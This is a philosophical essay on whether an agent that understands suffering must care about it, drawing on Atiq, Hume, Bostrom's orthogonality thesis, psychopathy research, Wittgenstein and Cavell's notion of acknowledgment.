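An agent might explain perfectly why it would be wrong to hurt the cook, yet not care whether anyone does. Many people would say such an agent doesn't really understand his suffering, because nobody who saw it clearly could be indifferent to it. Others think this confuses understanding with kindness. The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought both sides give knowledge too much importance.

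### Indifference as a kind of ignorance

Richard Boyd described a strong intuition among philosophers that a person unmoved by moral judgments must have "some sort of cognitive deficit". Sharon Street wrote that the holy grail of secular metaethics would be an account of exactly what mistake people make when they think others' suffering counts for nothing. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq tries to provide such an account. He thinks the traditional accounts appeal mainly to people who already believe that morality matters. For example, a Platonist says that callous people can't see the Good, but this won't persuade someone who doubts that the Good exists.

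Atiq therefore starts from a claim about perception that has nothing to do with ethics. Like Conee, he holds that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge, but he applies this to particular pains. If two people have burns that feel exactly alike, each knows his own pain by acquaintance and neither knows the other's. Applied to the cook and the rival who threw the oil, his argument runs roughly as follows:

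1. Knowing truths about a thing is no substitute for knowing it by acquaintance.
2. When the cook suffers, he is acquainted with a particular pain and with a felt aversion to that pain.
3. Nothing in how the pain and the aversion feel marks them as his and nobody else's.
4. So if the rival were acquainted with them too, he would feel the aversion as his own and want the cook's pain to stop.
5. So if the rival has no wish for the pain to stop, he lacks acquaintance with the cook's suffering.

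Line 3 needs the most defence. Hume reported that when he looked into himself he always found some perception, such as heat, love or pain, and never a self. Atiq thinks a weaker claim is enough, namely that a headache carries no mark of its owner. He asks us to imagine two people who share a brain and have one headache between them, each unaware that anyone else feels it. This would be hard to imagine, he says, if the headache did carry such a mark.

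One real case that comes close is that of Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of neural tissue. When one is hurt, both cry. But after a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt her sister's pain and that it had not hurt her, which seems to count against line 4. Atiq suggests that the connection may not have carried all of the unpleasantness, though he isn't sure what to make of the case.

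Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the rival would have some wish for the pain to stop. He might have stronger wishes, or he might stop feeling the pain by breaking the connection. A critic could also say that the rival would only be trying to end his own discomfort. Atiq replies that people in pain usually want *this* to stop, without thinking about whose pain it is, so the wish need not be selfish.

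### Why caring people lack this knowledge too

Atiq doubts that anyone has ever been acquainted with another person's pain and allows that it may be impossible. The cook's sister therefore lacks this knowledge, just as the rival does. Atiq accepts this, and he thinks the missing knowledge can still help explain indifference, much as the fact that a conjecture can't be proved may help explain why the mathematician who worked on it never won a Fields Medal. But the missing knowledge, which both of them lack, can't explain why the sister cares and the rival does not.

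Atiq uses empathy to explain that difference. When the sister imagines her brother's pain, she feels distress, much as she would if she had direct access to his mind. She could relieve her distress by helping him, by leaving the ward, or by taking an anti-empathy pill if there were one. Atiq thinks that someone who turns away because the distress is hard to bear is like someone who refuses to believe an unwelcome truth. If she stays and helps, she shows intellectual courage, a willingness to hold on to knowledge even when it is painful. Most of us ignore the number of blades of grass on a lawn, but this isn't cowardice, because we do it out of boredom, not fear.

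This describes people who feel distress and are tempted to escape it well, but if the rival feels none, he isn't turning away from anything. An agent without feelings could read the cook's record all night without needing courage. Atiq can say that the rival and the agent both lack knowledge, but the sister lacks it too. Simon Blackburn, whom Atiq quotes, doubts that we need a proof that callous people are making a mistake. He doesn't want decent behaviour to depend on whether philosophers can find such a proof.

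### A mind that felt everyone's pain

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, expects much more from shared feeling. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he calls digital computers "zombies" and contrasts them with full-spectrum superintelligence, which would combine great intelligence with a rich range of feelings. Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) compares such a mind to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. On this view, such a mind would understand our feelings better than we do, and it could not hurt us wantonly because it would feel our pain as its own.

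The claim covers only wanton harm, because such a mind could still hurt people for a good reason, as the nurse does when she changes the dressings. It also assumes that what the mind represents must affect what it wants. But people can imagine a toothache without wincing, and a cleverer mind might represent the cook's pain in great detail in a part of itself that had no influence on its actions. A defender could reply that the mind would then not feel the pain as its own. But if feeling a pain as one's own just means being moved to act by it, the claim is true by definition, and we learn little from it about what understanding requires.

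Pearce, in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, also says that without the experience of pleasure and pain "nothing inherently matters". If he is right, nothing inherently matters to an agent that feels neither. Such an agent could still have the goal of relieving pain, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without feeling cold, but it could equally have some other goal.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

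Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The rival can learn by reasoning that hot oil causes terrible burns, but what he does with this information depends on what he wants. Hume even claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, someone could know everything about the cook's pain, make no mistake in reasoning, and not care. Internalism about reasons descends from this view.

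Nick Bostrom applies a similar idea to artificial agents in his orthogonality thesis, the thesis that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. The forum post *quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* gives a stronger version, in which intelligence does not constrain an agent's goals at all. Bostrom's "nearly" is sensible, since an agent too simple to have the concept of money couldn't aim to get rich.

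An agent whose only goal is to count the tiles on hospital ceilings might predict the cook's pain better than any doctor, but use its predictions only to work out when the nurses will be in its way.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the tile-counting agent is possible, then predicting and explaining suffering do not require caring about it. But the example doesn't show that an agent could know what suffering is like, or that it is bad, and still not care. Atiq could accept the orthogonality thesis, because the tile counter isn't acquainted with anyone's pain. He could also accept much of what Hume says, because a felt aversion, not reasoning, moves the rival in line 4. Atiq and Hume differ over whether a desire can be part of knowing something. Atiq thinks that nobody could know the cook's suffering by acquaintance without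 wanting it to stop, whereas a follower of Hume would treat the knowledge and the wish as separate.

Atiq's view is convincing about one's own pain, at least if we set aside people with pain asymbolia. It is less convincing about knowing what someone else's pain is like. A surgeon who once burned his hand badly may remember the pain well, know that a burned cook's pain is similar, and feel nothing as he reads the cook's chart. He seems to know what the cook's pain is like even though he isn't acquainted with it.

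### What psychopaths understand

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and lack of remorse, seem to be real examples of people who understand suffering and don't care. Unlike Paul, they know what pain feels like, but researchers disagree about how well they understand harm to others.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopaths in British secure hospitals about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be acceptable. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction. They were also less likely than other patients to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong, which suggests that they did not understand why harming someone is wrong.

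But the psychopaths mostly went wrong by condemning breaches of convention as firmly as moral offences, perhaps to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive by telling prisoners how many of the acts in a test other people had judged wrong regardless of any rule, so condemning everything would not help. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, although some of the traits that make up the score were associated with poorer results. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave one interpretation in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

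The prisoners' success shows only that they could tell which acts other people consider wrong. They could have learned this from others, as the kitchen porter learned not to give out the waitress's address. Blair's finding about victims bears more directly on moral understanding, but his study was small, and people may leave out a reason they understand because it doesn't interest them.

Harma Meffert and colleagues reported in 2013 that psychopathic offenders may be able to share other people's feelings but seldom do so. The offenders watched films of hands, including some of one hand hurting another. Brain areas that are active when people themselves act or feel responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller. Brain activity can't show how well the offenders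 then understood the pain. But if they can share feelings when they try, their usual indifference may result from not trying. Danziger thought that his patients, too, made the effort only if they had enough empathy.

### The torturer

A torturer cares a great deal about suffering because he wants to cause it. To do this well, he has to understand his victim. He knows that waiting can be worse than the pain, that a short rest will make the next hour harder, and that a cellist is especially afraid for her hands. He may know what the pain is like because someone once tortured him. He also knows that the pain is bad for his victim, and he chose it for that reason.

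Atiq thinks that cruel people's desires probably depend on ignorance of what others suffer. A torturer may underestimate the pain he causes, as volunteers seemed to when they judged interrogation methods while comfortable themselves. But if he discovered that his methods hurt more than he had thought, he would probably be pleased.

According to Atiq, if the torturer felt his victim's pain as well, he would have some wish for it to stop. He might carry on anyway, since people will put up with a lot of pain to hurt someone they hate. Atiq also considers a mind acquainted with everyone's desires, which would share the torturer's wish to hurt as well as the victim's wish for relief. He replies that a utilitarian gives some weight to the desires of cruel people too, but that the needs of others outweigh them. Acquaintance alone would then not put this mind on the victim's side, because it would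 also have to weigh the desires. Even if agony always feels stronger than malice, it isn't obvious that one man's agony would outweigh the enjoyment of a large crowd of onlookers.

So it is hard to maintain that anyone who understands suffering must want to relieve it. We could make the weaker claim that understanding suffering requires being moved by it in some way, as the torturer is, but that would give us no reason to expect an agent that understands suffering to be kind.

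### Wittgenstein on saying "It hurts"

Atiq assumes that the cook knows something about his own pain that other people can at best approximate. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that we can speak of knowledge here at all, and Hacker defends him in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing that Someone is in Pain*. Hacker argues that the cook can't wonder whether he is in pain, any more than a player can castle in draughts, and that it makes no sense to speak of certainty where doubt is ruled out in this way. On this view, if the cook says, "I know I'm in pain," he is either joking or just saying that he is in pain.

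On this view, when the cook says "It hurts", he is expressing his pain, not reporting something he has observed inside himself. Children cry when they hurt themselves and later learn to say "It hurts" as well, so the words develop from the cry. Unlike a cry, the words can be true or false, and a person can use them to lie. Hacker adds that when someone has been injured, a cry is a criterion of pain, meaning that part of knowing how to use the word "pain" is taking the cry as a ground for saying he is in pain. A rash is instead a symptom of measles, because doctors had to discover that the two go together, whereas nobody discovered that cries go with pain.

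When her brother cries out in pain, the sister reaches for the call button. She doesn't need to compare him with herself to work out that he is in pain. Cashell (2011), in *New Criteria for Pain*, explains Wittgenstein's objection to the idea that she makes this comparison. She would have to imagine a pain she does not feel on the model of one she does, which is different from imagining her own pain moving from one hand to the other. Cashell describes sympathy as an extension of instinctive concern that comes before any reasoning. He also argues that it would be wrong to treat other people as though it were in doubt that they have minds, even if nobody can prove that they do.

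Hacker admits that Wittgenstein's account has not won much support, and quotes Crispin Wright, who called it "a dead duck". He thinks critics often misunderstand it, partly because they extend what Wittgenstein said about pain to beliefs and intentions. Bain (2009), in *McDowell and the Presentation of Pains*, sets out John McDowell's rival view that experiencing pain gives people a reason to judge that they are in pain, and that "I'm in pain" can state this judgement. If a doctor asks whether the pain is burning or throbbing, the cook may pause and attend to his hand before he answers, which seems more like making a judgement than crying out.

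If Wittgenstein is right, the informed agent has not missed a truth that the cook found by looking inward. But human talk about pain grows out of reactions like crying out and wincing at someone else's cry, and an agent that feels nothing has never had them. The agent can use the cook's cry as excellent evidence about his condition, but it doesn't respond to the cry as his sister does.

### The Corsican brothers

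In *Knowing and Acknowledging*, Cavell considers the sceptic who says that we can never know another person's pain because we can't feel it. Followers of Wittgenstein had answered that two people with the same illness can have the same headache. Cavell thought that this appeal to ordinary speech does not refute the sceptic. Two people may own the same model of car, but when one gets a flat tyre, it matters whose it is. He instead imagines a case in which one person does feel another's pain.

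*Zhenzhi and Acknowledgment in Wang Yangming and Stanley Cavell* (Day 2012) explains the example, which comes from the 1941 film *The Corsican Brothers*. The second brother feels everything that happens to the first and nothing else. If the first cuts his finger on another continent, the second feels that very pain, but the second feels nothing when he cuts his own finger. He therefore has the acquaintance with another's pain that Atiq says nobody has ever had.

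Day explains that the second brother still doesn't know the first's pain in the way we want other people to know ours. For him, "My brother is in pain" means no more than "I am in pain", and the pain leaves him no room to respond to his brother as a separate person. Cavell says that his having the pain is "more like an effect of that pain than a response to it". He wants a doctor to treat his brother's finger, but only as other people want a dentist to treat their own teeth. The first brother doesn't know the second's pain in that way either. He has to infer it from his own, and if he also feels sorry for his brother, he does so as anyone would.

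The example is a problem for both Atiq and Qualia Computing, since each describes a mind that feels another's pain as its own. Atiq could reply that the second brother may also know whose finger is bleeding. But he could know that, and care about his brother, without feeling the pain, so his concern for his brother doesn't seem to come from the pain itself.

### Acknowledgment

Cavell thought that we want other people to acknowledge our pain, not to be certain of it. In an example from Day, a teacher can know that he is late for class without acknowledging it. To acknowledge it, he has to know it and do or reveal something because of that knowledge.

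Saito, in *Acknowledgment Beyond Empathy*, quotes Cavell as saying that a failure to know may be just a blank, whereas a failure to acknowledge is "the presence of something", such as callousness, coldness or exhaustion. A nurse who ignores the cook at the end of a double shift may know exactly how much he hurts. The torturer need not be ignorant either. Cavell includes *Schadenfreude*, pleasure in someone else's misfortune, among the things we may feel when another person suffers.

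It is unclear how this applies to an agent without feelings. A morphine pump that doesn't respond to the cook isn't callous, because it has no response to withhold. According to Day, acknowledging others takes an ability that people already have, though something in them may hold it back. If an agent never had this ability, its indifference would be more like the pump's than the torturer's, however much it knew about the cook.

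### Whether this changes the subject

One might object that we asked whether the agent understands suffering, but Cavell describes how it ought to treat people who suffer. Acknowledgment would then be ordinary knowledge plus suitable conduct. Day describes a man who refuses to help someone he is angry with after she falls and hurts herself. We might tell him, "But you really know she's in pain!", and we would say this because he does know. Cavell himself accepts that people who fail to acknowledge someone's suffering may know about it.

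Day compares Cavell with the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who held that knowledge and action are one. His pupil Xu Ai objected that people often know how they should treat their parents but fail to do it. Wang answered that such people "simply do not yet know". For him, real knowing is a different achievement from ordinary knowing, not ordinary knowing with action added. The critic could accept this use of the word and reply that the angry man lacks real knowing but still knows, in the critic's sense, that the woman was in pain.

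A better reply considers what people mean when they complain that nobody understands them. Suppose the cook tells his surgeon, "You don't understand." The surgeon could describe the damage to the cook's nerves and correctly predict his pain for the rest of the night, but this would probably make the cook feel worse. He is complaining about how the surgeon treats him, not about what the surgeon knows. If the surgeon puts down the chart, sits down and says, "You're dreading tomorrow," the cook could reasonably say that the surgeon now understands, even though the surgeon may have learned nothing new. In cases like this, responding to someone is part of understanding him, so Cavell has not changed the subject.

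The reply works for understanding in the sixth sense, responding to suffering, but a torturer can still predict and explain pain as well as anyone. Even in the sixth sense, saying the right words is not enough. A swindler after the cook's savings could sit in the same chair and correctly say, "You're dreading tomorrow," but he would not have acknowledged the dread, because he doesn't care what happens to the cook. He could learn everything about the cook's pain without starting to care.
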